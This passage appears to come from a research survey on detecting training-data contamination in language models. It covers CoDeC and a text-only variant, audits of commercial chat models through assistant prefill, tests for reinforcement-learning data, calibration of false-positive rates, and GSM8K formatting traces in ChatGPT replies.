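An AUC doesn't provide a cutoff for suspicious scores. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. Unseen datasets can score as high as 60% if their texts have little in common, because the added text is then mostly noise. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

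Qwen 2.5's CoDeC score was 100% on the training split of GSM8K and 27% on the test split, which fits its developers' statement that they trained on the training split and removed questions that overlapped with the test split. But CoDeC doesn't always separate questions a model was trained on from ones it wasn't so well. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, its score was also high on MMLU questions they had held back. Training on rephrased questions raised the score on the originals too. A high score could therefore come from training on the dataset itself or on something very similar.

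The test can also fail because of the model. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored over 99% on every dataset. It had been tuned so heavily for chat and reasoning that it tended to end the text and start a conversation, so almost any added context made its predictions worse. Very large models tend to score low. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, stayed below 20% on every benchmark, while a much smaller relative scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorization, so a low score for a large model is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the dataset.

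### A version that needs only text

Most commercial APIs return few or no token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, therefore replaced the probabilities with a cruder measurement, whether the model's next token is the one in the document. For each position they test, they make two queries:

1. Send the document's true text up to that position, and check whether the model continues with the correct token.
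2. Send the same text with excerpts from similar documents in front, and check again.

The shift at that position is +1 if the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turned a right one into a wrong one, and 0 if nothing changed. If μ is the average of all the shifts that aren't zero, the contamination score is

S = (1 − μ)/2.

With h positions where the context helped and u where it hurt, μ = (h − u)/(h + u), so S = u/(h + u). The score is simply the share of changes that were for the worse. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two patent texts and the smaller model Pythia 410M:

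| Document | Helped | Hurt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On testing semiconductors, from the training data | 2 | 11 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| On an electronic device, from 2025 | 10 | 1 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Added context can introduce errors only where the model was right without it, and can correct only what the model got wrong. The model already predicts much of a memorized text correctly, so context has many chances to introduce errors, which is part of why the method works. But text can also be easy to predict because it is full of stock phrases, so the score doesn't measure memorization alone.

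### Choosing the positions

Only about 10% of positions change when Lau and colleagues add context, so an investigator who picks positions at random wastes about nine queries in ten. The investigator would need roughly 10 times as many positions to estimate μ as precisely as someone who knew which ones change.

Lau and colleagues look for likely positions by comparing the document with the added context. For each position, they count how many of the tokens immediately before it also appear as an unbroken run in the context. They test the positions with the longest runs first, up to 16 per document, and skip runs of one token and the first ten tokens of the document. They name the rule after the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with or without gaps, but the rule as specified counts only unbroken runs.

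A made-up example shows why these positions are informative. Suppose the context contains "a method of manufacturing an electronic device" and the document contains "a method of manufacturing a semiconductor". The word after "manufacturing" is "an" in the context but "a" in the document. A model that has memorized the document would predict "a" without the context and might switch to "an" when the context is added. If the document also had "an" there, the context would help a model that wasn't trained on the document predict the correct word.

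The rule reaches the same accuracy as random selection with about a third as many queries. It also favors positions where context helps, which lowers the scores of both seen and unseen documents. In one experiment, the share of harmful changes on seen data was 35.7% with random positions and 20.4% with the rule. Scores are therefore comparable only if the investigator used the same rule for all of them.

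The choice of context also matters. Lau and colleagues take 100 tokens from each of the three documents in the dataset that share the most vocabulary with the one they are testing. On two small models, this gave an AUC of 0.817, against 0.716 with randomly chosen documents. Using 16 documents instead of one made almost no difference. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, note that an earlier context-based test, ReCaLL, owed some of its reported success to a specially selected piece of context. An investigator should fix the rule for choosing context before looking at any scores.

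With 100 documents, 16 positions in each and 2 queries per position, a test of one dataset takes at most

100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls.

Testing every position in 100 documents of 500 tokens would take 100,000 queries. Lau and colleagues spent at most $133 testing five commercial models with twelve datasets each.

### Results on models with public training data

Lau and colleagues tested the method on 11 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.952 for whole datasets, almost as high as the 0.961 they measured for CoDeC, which uses token probabilities. The method did much worse on single documents, where the average AUC was 0.780.

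They also set a threshold for each model using only the other models' unseen datasets. With these thresholds, the test detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of those nine came from the same collection of 2025 patents, perhaps because patents contain so much standard phrasing.

A weakness of this check is that the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones and often of a different kind. A classifier that read only the texts, without querying any language model, could partly tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.718). To rule out such differences as the cause, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M on GSM8K, on a set of programming problems called MBPP, on both, or on neither:

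| Fine-tuned on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that the score can measure exposure rather than the kind of text, at least for a small model after four passes through the data.

Pretraining data mostly remained detectable after later tuning. The AUC stayed at 0.968 for two Pythia models after instruction tuning and preference optimization, and rose slightly for two RWKV-4 models. For OLMo 7B, it fell from 0.910 to 0.859. These figures are for pretraining datasets, so they don't show that the method can detect datasets used for tuning.

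Lau and colleagues also fine-tuned 14 models for one pass on randomly chosen subsets of 16 document collections. Their method with added context got an average AUC of 0.858. When they spent the same number of calls counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly without any context, the AUC was at least 0.92. On the base models, the same count had reached at most 0.79. Added context therefore seems most useful for finding pretraining data, and a simpler measure may be enough for data that the developer used recently and in concentrated form.

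### Audits of Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi

A chat model normally replies to a text instead of continuing it. To get around this, Lau and colleagues used assistant prefill, an API feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In a check, the correct token was the most probable one at 74.1% of positions without added chat formatting, 72.6% with prefill, and only 1.6% with the text in an ordinary user message. The method therefore needs more than ordinary chat access, and some providers have already withdrawn prefill from newer models.

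As negative controls, Lau and colleagues used two datasets from 2026. One consists of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and the other of Reddit posts. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
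| AIME 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reddit 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

All three models were almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, yet its scores are close to those of the Reddit posts. The 95% intervals overlap even for the largest difference, 0.58 against 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since the test fails to detect Wikipedia, the low scores on GSM8K and MMLU are no reason to think that the developers left those benchmarks out.

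The controls may also be imperfect. The developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro haven't said when their training data end, so those data could include some of the 2026 material. Kimi's provider also didn't allow the setting that makes replies nearly deterministic. That probably wasn't the main problem, because on six open models even a much more random setting lowered the AUC only from 0.811 to 0.771.

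The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are unusable. Despite the prefill, about 93% of replies without added context were in the assistant's own voice instead of continuing the document. Opus produced the correct next token at 0.5% of positions and Sonnet at 1.2%. Opus's score of 1.00 on a set of competition math problems came from three changes in a single document, and its 0.95 on medical papers came from replies that reformatted the text or commented on it. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have accused Anthropic of training on both datasets.

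The test is also less precise for more capable models. If a model already predicts nearly every token of a familiar text correctly, and added context rarely changes its predictions, few positions count toward the score. With 16 positions in each of 100 documents, there are 1,600 predictions. If 10% of them change, a score of 0.5 has a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5/160) = 0.04. If only 1% change, the standard error is about 0.13, and a difference like the one between Wikipedia and Reddit would be meaningless. Lau and colleagues suggest using harder or rarer passages, where context could change more predictions.

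Other black-box tests have had mixed results on commercial models. Janicki and colleagues tried four, including one that has the model pick a genuine passage from a set of paraphrases, on six models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AUC was about 0.5 for all of them. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports more success from estimating the probability of each word using many sampled continuations. On commercial models, this detected an average of 42% of the texts labeled as training data at a false positive rate of 5%. Such figures depend on how the researchers chose the labels, because the developers don't publish which texts they trained on. Janicki and colleagues, for example, assumed that the models had seen their older texts.

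### Questions used in reinforcement learning

Tests based on text probabilities work poorly for reinforcement learning because, unlike pretraining and instruction tuning, it doesn't train the model to reproduce specific text. With verifiable rewards, only the correctness of the model's own answer counts, so the wording of a reference solution needn't become more probable.

Exposure can still affect behavior. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared Qwen2-7B's accuracy on math problems used in its reinforcement learning with its accuracy on similar problems left out of it. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, while tests based on text probabilities found little. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which assumes access to the model's weights, likewise finds that changes in behavior are a better sign of exposure than how well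 the model fits a fixed answer.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-Critique. The tester has the model answer a question, shows it that answer, and asks for a different line of reasoning. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to a few solution paths that earned rewards, so if the new answer closely resembles the old one, the question was more likely in the training data.

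They compare the model's uncertainty at each step rather than the words. The entropy at step t is

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Each answer gives a sequence of entropies, E₁ and E₂, and the score is

cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer).

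Tao and colleagues pad the shorter sequence with zeros and then compute the cosine similarity. It is close to 1 if the model was uncertain at the same points in both answers.

Tao and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, but their algorithm needs token probabilities, so it is gray-box in the terms used here. An API that returns only text is not enough. The algorithm doesn't need the probabilities of all tokens, though, and using only the three most probable at each step lowered the AUC on AIME 2025 from 0.72 to 0.70.

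The researchers tested the method by adding known questions to the reinforcement-learning data of small open models. The average AUC over two AIME exams and two kinds of logic puzzle was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The average was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which they tested only on the AIME exams. These scores are better than those of the tests based on text probabilities, which were mostly near 0.5, but the method is still far from reliable. Each AIME test also had only 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, so an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18.

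Another difficulty is that earlier exposure to a popular benchmark can evidently hide its later use in reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on half of the GSM8K test questions, and the AUC was only 0.59. When they kept only the 10% of questions with the weakest signs of exposure in pretraining, the AUC rose to 0.88.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, propose a test that really does need only text. They sample many answers to the same question and measure how many characters or tokens would have to change to turn one answer into another, relative to the length of the longer one. For each answer they find the distance to its nearest neighbor, and their score, Min-kNN Distance, is the average of the k smallest of these distances. A low score means that the model keeps writing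 nearly the same solution. They also retested Self-Critique on models they trained themselves with Tao and colleagues' set-up. The table gives the AUCs for the two kinds of logic puzzle, Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) and SAT (can a set of logical conditions all be true?):

| Model and puzzle | Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | Min-kNN Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
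| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Self-Critique did no better than guessing in the retest, so its original results may depend on details of the training or the implementation. Min-kNN Distance did better, with an average AUC of 0.70 when four publicly released models are included. For those four, however, the seen questions came from the models' own training sets and the unseen ones from other benchmarks, so some of the difference could come from the type or difficulty of the questions. Answers to unseen questions also become more alike during reinforcement learning, though less than answers to seen questions do. An investigator therefore needs matched new questions to know how much similarity to expect.

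### The missing instruction

None of these tests can show which instruction a developer paired with a text or question, because the text is the same whatever the instruction. Zawalski and colleagues advise leaving out labels and instructions, because wording that differs from the training data lowers the score even for a dataset the model has seen.

A test on the questions might miss the dataset. In the standard form of instruction tuning that Tao and colleagues describe, only the response counts toward the training objective, so the model isn't directly trained to predict the question. An investigator could test the response text instead, but would need the responses that the developer used. For GSM8K, the published solutions are a reasonable guess, though the developer may have written new ones.

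An investigator with suitable responses could look for a (task, instruction) pair by combining this approach with the wording test. The model would have to predict a response better after the suspected instruction than after equivalent ones, and by a larger margin on the suspected dataset than on matched new questions. Neither CoDeC nor the black-box version by Lau and colleagues makes that comparison.

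## Measuring error rates on models whose tuning data are public

A CoT gain of 2 points on GSM8K is evidence that a developer trained a model on GSM8K with a CoT instruction only if gains that small are rare on tasks outside the tuning mix. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT because OpenAI hasn't published its tuning mix, but they can check it for open models whose developers have published theirs.

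### Setting a threshold

A calibration study could go as follows:

1. Choose several models with published tuning mixes, and list tasks inside and outside each mix.
2. Match every inside task with an outside task of the same type, length, difficulty and answer format.
3. Run the same prompts on all of them, and score the replies with the same program.
4. For each possible threshold t, calculate the two rates below and plot one against the other.
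5. Pick the threshold with the most hits at a tolerable false positive rate, and test it on models that played no part in the choice.

The two rates are

hit rate = inside tasks with a gain below t / all inside tasks,

false positive rate = outside tasks with a gain below t / all outside tasks.

If the CoT gain contains no information about training, both rates rise together as t rises, and the plot is a diagonal line with an AUC of 0.5. Wording tests need the same calibration. Using Bayes' rule to turn a test result into odds also requires both rates.

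The number of outside tasks limits how low a false positive rate the study can establish. If n independent outside tasks produce no false positives, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 outside tasks, five times as many datasets as Chen and colleagues used in total.

A benchmark absent from a model's public tuning data may still be in its pretraining data, so it isn't always a clean outside task. Anand (2026) points out in *How Much Is Left Matters* that the developers of Olmo 3 removed matches with benchmarks such as MATH from its midtraining and post-training data, but not from its pretraining data. Tasks written after the model's release avoid this problem.

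Anand audited a test that checks whether a model can complete a benchmark problem from its opening words, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions as negative controls. Given the first 40% or 60% of each problem, seven open models never completed one exactly. With 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% for the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to guess. Because the false positive rate depends on how much of the problem is shown, a study has to calibrate the exact procedure that the investigator will use.

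### False alarms from the CoT gain

There seems to be no published calibration of the CoT gain, but results in *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) allow a rough estimate of its false positive rate. They tested Flan-T5-11B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, with direct answers and with CoT. They also tuned the model further on 1.84 million worked explanations for 1,060 tasks, always with "Let's think step by step", to produce CoT-T5-11B. Neither tuning mix included BIG-Bench Hard.

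The table shows how many of 23 BIG-Bench Hard datasets different thresholds would flag, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Flag a task if its CoT gain over direct answers is | Flan-T5-11B | CoT-T5-11B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below +5 points | 23 of 23 | 17 of 23 |
| Below 0 | 18 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Below −5 points | 7 of 23 | 5 of 23 |

On Flan-T5-11B, an investigator who treated any gain under 5 points as a sign of training would falsely flag all 23 tasks.

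The false positive rate for ChatGPT could well be lower. Flan-T5 often wrote no steps even when the prompt asked for them, so Kim and colleagues forced it to produce at least eight tokens before answering. Steps of that quality may not help on any task, and a careful investigator would first exclude tasks where steps don't matter. The baseline also differs from the bare question that Chen and colleagues mainly used. Kim and colleagues don't report both accuracies for tasks inside the mix, so there is no hit rate to compare with these figures.

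When the baseline is direct answers, training on CoT can increase the gain from CoT prompting, whereas investigators look for a decrease. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on their public mix, once with its CoT data and once without. The version tuned with CoT data had a zero-shot accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard of 26.2% for direct answers and 33.9% for CoT, a gain of 7.7 points. The version tuned without CoT data scored 18.2% both ways. Kim and colleagues' further tuning likewise raised the gain of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, from −3.1 to +2.2 points.

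A likely explanation is that these models had to learn how to use steps from the CoT data, and the baseline kept them from using what they learned. If the baseline were a bare question, a model tuned on CoT might write steps in both conditions, and the gain would shrink instead.

The scoring method can matter as much as the training. Before tuning it further, Kim and colleagues tested nominally the same 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 for which Longpre and colleagues found a gain of 7.7 points. The two results differ by nearly 11 points, more than most thresholds anyone would set. Kim and colleagues averaged over 27 datasets instead of 23, and for direct answers on classification tasks they took the most probable option instead of reading a written reply. Standard software doesn't solve the problem, since *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that common open-source evaluation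 tools significantly underestimate zero-shot CoT accuracy on GSM8K.

### Four versions of one model

Even a well-calibrated threshold would not explain why a gain is small. To find that out, researchers could tune the same base model four times and control what each version sees, much as Wei and colleagues left out whole clusters of tasks for FLAN. For GSM8K and "Let's think step by step", the mixes could be:

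| Version | GSM8K | CoT instruction | Other arithmetic word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | Yes | Yes, with GSM8K | No |
| Task alone | Yes | No | No |
| Related tasks | No | Yes, with the other word problems | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

All four mixes would also contain unrelated tasks, such as translation, to make them equal in size. Every math problem would come with a worked solution, because if the task-alone version had only answers, a difference between it and the pair version could come from the solutions rather than the instruction.

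The researchers would then give each version GSM8K test questions and newly written ones, with and without the CoT instruction, and record both the CoT gain over the bare question and how often the model writes steps unasked. The comparisons isolate different things:

- Pair against task alone shows what the instruction adds when the questions and solutions are the same.
- Pair against related tasks shows whether GSM8K itself matters, or whether any word problems with the same instruction would do.
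- Related tasks against neither shows how far a habit learned on similar problems spreads to GSM8K.
- Task alone against neither shows the effect of GSM8K and its worked solutions without the instruction.

Chen and colleagues' inference works only if the pair version has clearly the smallest gain, and it may not. The task-alone version is trained to write a solution directly after a bare question, as in the no-instruction condition. The pair version is trained on solutions that always follow the instruction, so it might write steps less often when the instruction is missing. A small gain would then be evidence against training with the instruction. This prediction is based on how the training works and needs testing.

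Comparing the pair version with the task-alone version doesn't quite isolate the effect of the pairing, because only the pair version has the instruction anywhere in its mix. Isolating it requires a fifth version, tuned on GSM8K without the instruction and logic puzzles with it.

Wei and colleagues have already trained FLAN variants without instructions, including one with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. The full experiment is also practical on a small model, since it takes only 15 training runs, three for each of the five versions.

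The closest existing experiment measures accuracy, not the CoT gain. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned Llama 2 13B on mixes that came progressively closer to a target task. They used two targets, both forms of natural language inference. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and MNLI asks how one sentence bears on the truth of another. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs:

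| Tuning mix | QNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| Generation and language-understanding tasks, no inference | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus the other inference task | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus the target itself | 74.4 | 64.8 |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on QNLI and 33% on MNLI. On both target tasks, accuracy rose most when other kinds of language-understanding tasks were added to the tuning mix, before it contained any inference tasks. Compared with a model that scored 54.3% on QNLI, one that scored 68.0% would look well trained on the task, though neither had seen QNLI in tuning.

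Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that the overall trend is not statistically significant, which they attribute to having so few target tasks. But on QNLI, the three runs tuned on the target scored between 73.7% and 75.0%, above all the other runs. Runs tuned without any inference task scored between 60.4% and 69.4%, and those tuned with MNLI scored between 66.5% and 69.5%. So from this experiment we can distinguish tuning on the target from tuning on a related task, but we can't clearly distinguish a related task from unrelated ones.

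### Transfer between tuning tasks

How much fine-tuning improves a model on a type of task that isn't in its tuning data depends on which types are. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured this in 751 fine-tuning runs. They had GPT-5-mini write eight types of task, mostly from neuroscience papers, and tuned models on many combinations of them. Each run used 6,000 examples, none of the type being tested.

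One type was multi-hop questions, which require combining several pieces of information. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Tuning | Accuracy on multi-hop questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20% |
| All seven other types, in equal parts | 22% |
| Four types selected to help | 34% |

An investigator who looked only at the increase in accuracy from 20% to 34% could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the tuning mix included multi-hop questions, whatever caused the increase. Some of it may come from style, because the scoring accepted an answer if it was similar enough to the reference, and tuning could have taught the model to phrase answers in the expected way. All the task types also came from the same collection of papers, which may make transfer easier than it is between unrelated datasets.

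Transfer between task types can also be negative, and it can differ by direction. Replacing an average task type with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while replacing one with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Critiques of research methods lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9.7 points. Choosing "related" tasks by how similar they look is therefore risky. The four-model design should include several variants of the related-tasks version, each with different tasks, because a single poor choice could hide the spread of a habit.

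### Training on the test task

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between published models. For their 56 base models, which had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted each benchmark with

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy from guessing. More compute doesn't raise accuracy below the point c, and α is the rate at which accuracy improves above it. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are on average at equal compute.

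This lead of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K was no longer statistically significant once every model had the same fine-tuning. For MMLU, the fine-tuning data were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. With this adjustment, the apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy at each level of compute, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

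The researchers also checked that the method could detect and remove a difference they had created themselves. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies gained a lead over the originals much like that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared when both groups received further task training. This positive control makes the explanation much more convincing than the disappearance of the original gap alone would.

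Exposure to a kind of task is probably more common than contamination because it results from ordinary decisions that developers have no reason to avoid. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining data to resemble question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their data mixtures partly by testing them on benchmarks. Contamination happens only when particular test questions get into the data, and many developers try to filter those out.

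Task exposure is also hard to trace to one dataset, because many datasets can have the same effect. Fine-tuning on the MMLU-style questions removed the newer models' advantage on a multiple-choice version of HellaSwag as well. A high score may therefore show that a model has practiced multiple choice, but not which dataset it practiced on.

### False alarms on clean models

Researchers who look for poisoned tuning data face a similar problem, because ordinary tuning also changes a model's replies. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports results for a detection test on 30 models tuned only on clean data. The test flags a task if some new word or phrase recurs in at least 60% of the tuned model's replies but never occurs in the base model's. It raised no false alarms in 430 evaluations of single tasks. Without the comparison with the base model, it raised 96 false alarms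 across 28 of the 30 models.

Some of the clean models had also trained on the suspected task, with its normal responses. Results on these models show whether the test reacts to the planted content or only to training on the task. The task-alone version would serve the same purpose in a study of the CoT instruction.

The number of tasks tested had a large effect. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested only the three tasks on which each tuned model differed most from its base model, they flagged 1 of the 30 clean models. When they tested all 141 candidate tasks, they flagged 21. With a false positive rate of f per task and m independent tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

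1 − (1 − f)^m.

If the tests are independent, a false positive rate of 0.85% per task would flag 70% of models on at least one of 141 tasks, which matches the share of models that were flagged. For the twelve datasets in the ChatGPT study, a test with a 5% false positive rate would raise at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Investigators should therefore report every dataset they tried and account for the number of datasets when setting the threshold.

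### From small open models to large closed ones

Thresholds from small open models probably don't carry over to large closed ones, though some patterns of transfer do. Siboni and Rostami's estimates of which task types help or hurt correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 between Qwen3 models of different sizes, and at 0.88 between Qwen3 and Mistral. With a second collection of texts, on cancer immunotherapy, the correlation was below 0.55. Even when effects correlate strongly, they can differ in magnitude, and a threshold depends on magnitude.

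The effect of instruction tuning can reverse with model size. Wei and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. A researcher who calibrated on the small models would expect tuning to lower accuracy on held-out tasks, and could mistake an ordinary improvement in a large model for evidence that it was trained on the task.

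A threshold from Flan-T5 would also flag nearly every task on a closed model that reasons by default.

It is safer to measure the false positive rate on the closed model itself, using newly written tasks that match the suspected one. Another option is to compare it with other developers' models on the same questions. Anand did this for the completion test, counting a completion as suspicious only if models from other families typically did badly on the same problem. With 60% of each problem visible, the share of flagged MATH problems fell from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. For the CoT gain, one could similarly subtract the other models' median gain. But this also removes the signal from any dataset that most developers used, and GSM8K may well be one.

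The hit rate is harder to measure because it requires tasks that the developer is known to have used. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's training split, but one case is far too few to estimate a rate. Later training may also lower the hit rate. An earlier study that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of 500 MATH problems exactly. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek tuned from that model, completed only 2.6%. Anand considers this consistent with a missed detection but not proof of one. Until someone measures hit rates on heavily trained models, a negative result on a closed model is weak evidence that its developer left the task out.

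## Looking for traces of a dataset in the output itself

Chen and colleagues print one reply from ChatGPT that is better evidence about its training than any of the accuracies they report. The prompt contained only the question of how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he averages 25 a minute. ChatGPT multiplied 25 by 3 and the result by 5, wrote the first step as `25*3=<<25*3=75>>75`, and ended with `\boxed{375}`. It added the angle brackets and the box without being asked to, and Chen and colleagues don't comment on them.

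### Where the brackets and the box come from

The brackets are GSM8K's calculator notation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the dataset at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They found that their models often made calculation mistakes, so they added annotations to the training solutions. When a model begins an annotation, a calculator fills in the result. OpenAI, not the problem writers, added the annotations, using code and a fine-tuned model. The copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has them in most solutions, for example `48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24`.

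Other researchers also find the notation unusual. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes it as "not standard", and *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) treats it as "jargon" that a general-purpose model wouldn't normally use.

Writing the final answer inside `\boxed{}` is a convention of MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, boxed every final answer so that a program could find it. GSM8K marks its final answers with `####` instead.

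The box is a much weaker trace than the brackets because `\boxed` is an ordinary command in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, and anyone writing up a solution might use it. *MATH Level 5*, a test by the research group Epoch AI, uses the hardest MATH problems. Its prompt specifies a different format and tells models they don't need `\boxed`, presumably because many use it by default.

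*Reasoning Graph Enhanced Exemplars Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2024) quotes GSM8K's own solution to the punches problem, so we can compare it with ChatGPT's two replies:

| Text | First step | Second step | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, question only | `25*3=<<25*3=75>>75` | `75*5=<<75*5=375>>375` | `\boxed{375}` |
| ChatGPT, CoT instruction | 25 × 3 = 75, with units | 75 × 5 = 375, with units | In a sentence |
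| GSM8K's solution | `5*3=<<5*3=15>>15` | `25*15=<<25*15=375>>375` | `####` and the number |

ChatGPT used GSM8K's notation but not GSM8K's solution, which first works out the length of the fight. The problem is probably a test question, since Chen and colleagues used 1,319 questions from GSM8K, the size of its test split. The reply therefore suggests that ChatGPT was trained on text in GSM8K's notation, but not that it was trained on this test question with its answer.

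Neither dataset combines the brackets with the box. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on both datasets and converted the final answers to one format so that a single program could score them. Another copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face similarly pairs the annotated solutions with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. ChatGPT could also have merged the two formats by itself. Both explanations fit OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4's training data included parts of MATH and GSM8K.

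### Why a small detail can outweigh an accuracy

A general tendency to write out steps could explain ChatGPT's nearly equal accuracy on GSM8K with and without the CoT instruction, but it wouldn't explain the brackets. They don't help solve the problem, so a model that had never seen them would be unlikely to write them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on GSM8K's solutions writes the brackets in one reply out of 10, and a model not trained on them does so in one out of 10,000. By Bayes' rule, a reply with brackets then multiplies the odds of such training by 1,000, so someone who started at even odds ends up 99.9% sure. In the less favorable of the two earlier examples, unasked steps multiplied the odds by only 1.5.

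A missing trace is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the dataset. With the same numbers, a reply without brackets multiplies the odds by about 0.9, which lowers the same person's estimate from 50% to 47%. A trace that rarely appears can still be strong evidence when it does, provided it almost never appears without the training.

The brackets appear in thousands of solutions, but a more specific detail would point to a single example. In one problem in the Hugging Face copy, a girl named Julie is reading a book, but the solution calls her Maila. Nobody would get that name by solving the problem, so a model that called her Maila when answering it would almost certainly have seen this solution or a text derived from it.

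### The training stage and the instruction

We can't tell from the brackets at which stage ChatGPT learned them. OpenAI put GSM8K in a public web repository in 2021, so a developer who collects web pages for pretraining could pick it up by accident. The repository also contains solutions to every test question by four of OpenAI's own systems, presumably in the same notation. The developer could also have added the dataset on purpose, in pretraining or in instruction tuning.

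The prompt's format makes pretraining a somewhat more plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues wrote "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, as a web page might when it prints a problem with its solution. A model could continue such a text in the style of the source even if it had never been tuned on GSM8K.

The two replies are also slight evidence that OpenAI did not pair GSM8K with "Let's think step by step". If it had, the brackets should be at least as likely to appear when the prompt includes that instruction, but they appeared only when it was left out. This fits better with training on solutions that came directly after the question. However, there is only one printed reply to each prompt, and another sample might have shown the opposite.

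Anyone with all the replies could check this in minutes by counting brackets for each condition and dataset. If brackets appeared on GSM8K but not on matched new problems, that would suggest that the model recognizes the dataset's questions, while brackets on all word problems would mean that it had learned a general format. ChatGPT evidently didn't use brackets on every word problem, because its answer to the blocks problem, which was also prompted without an instruction, has none.

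### Asking a model for training examples

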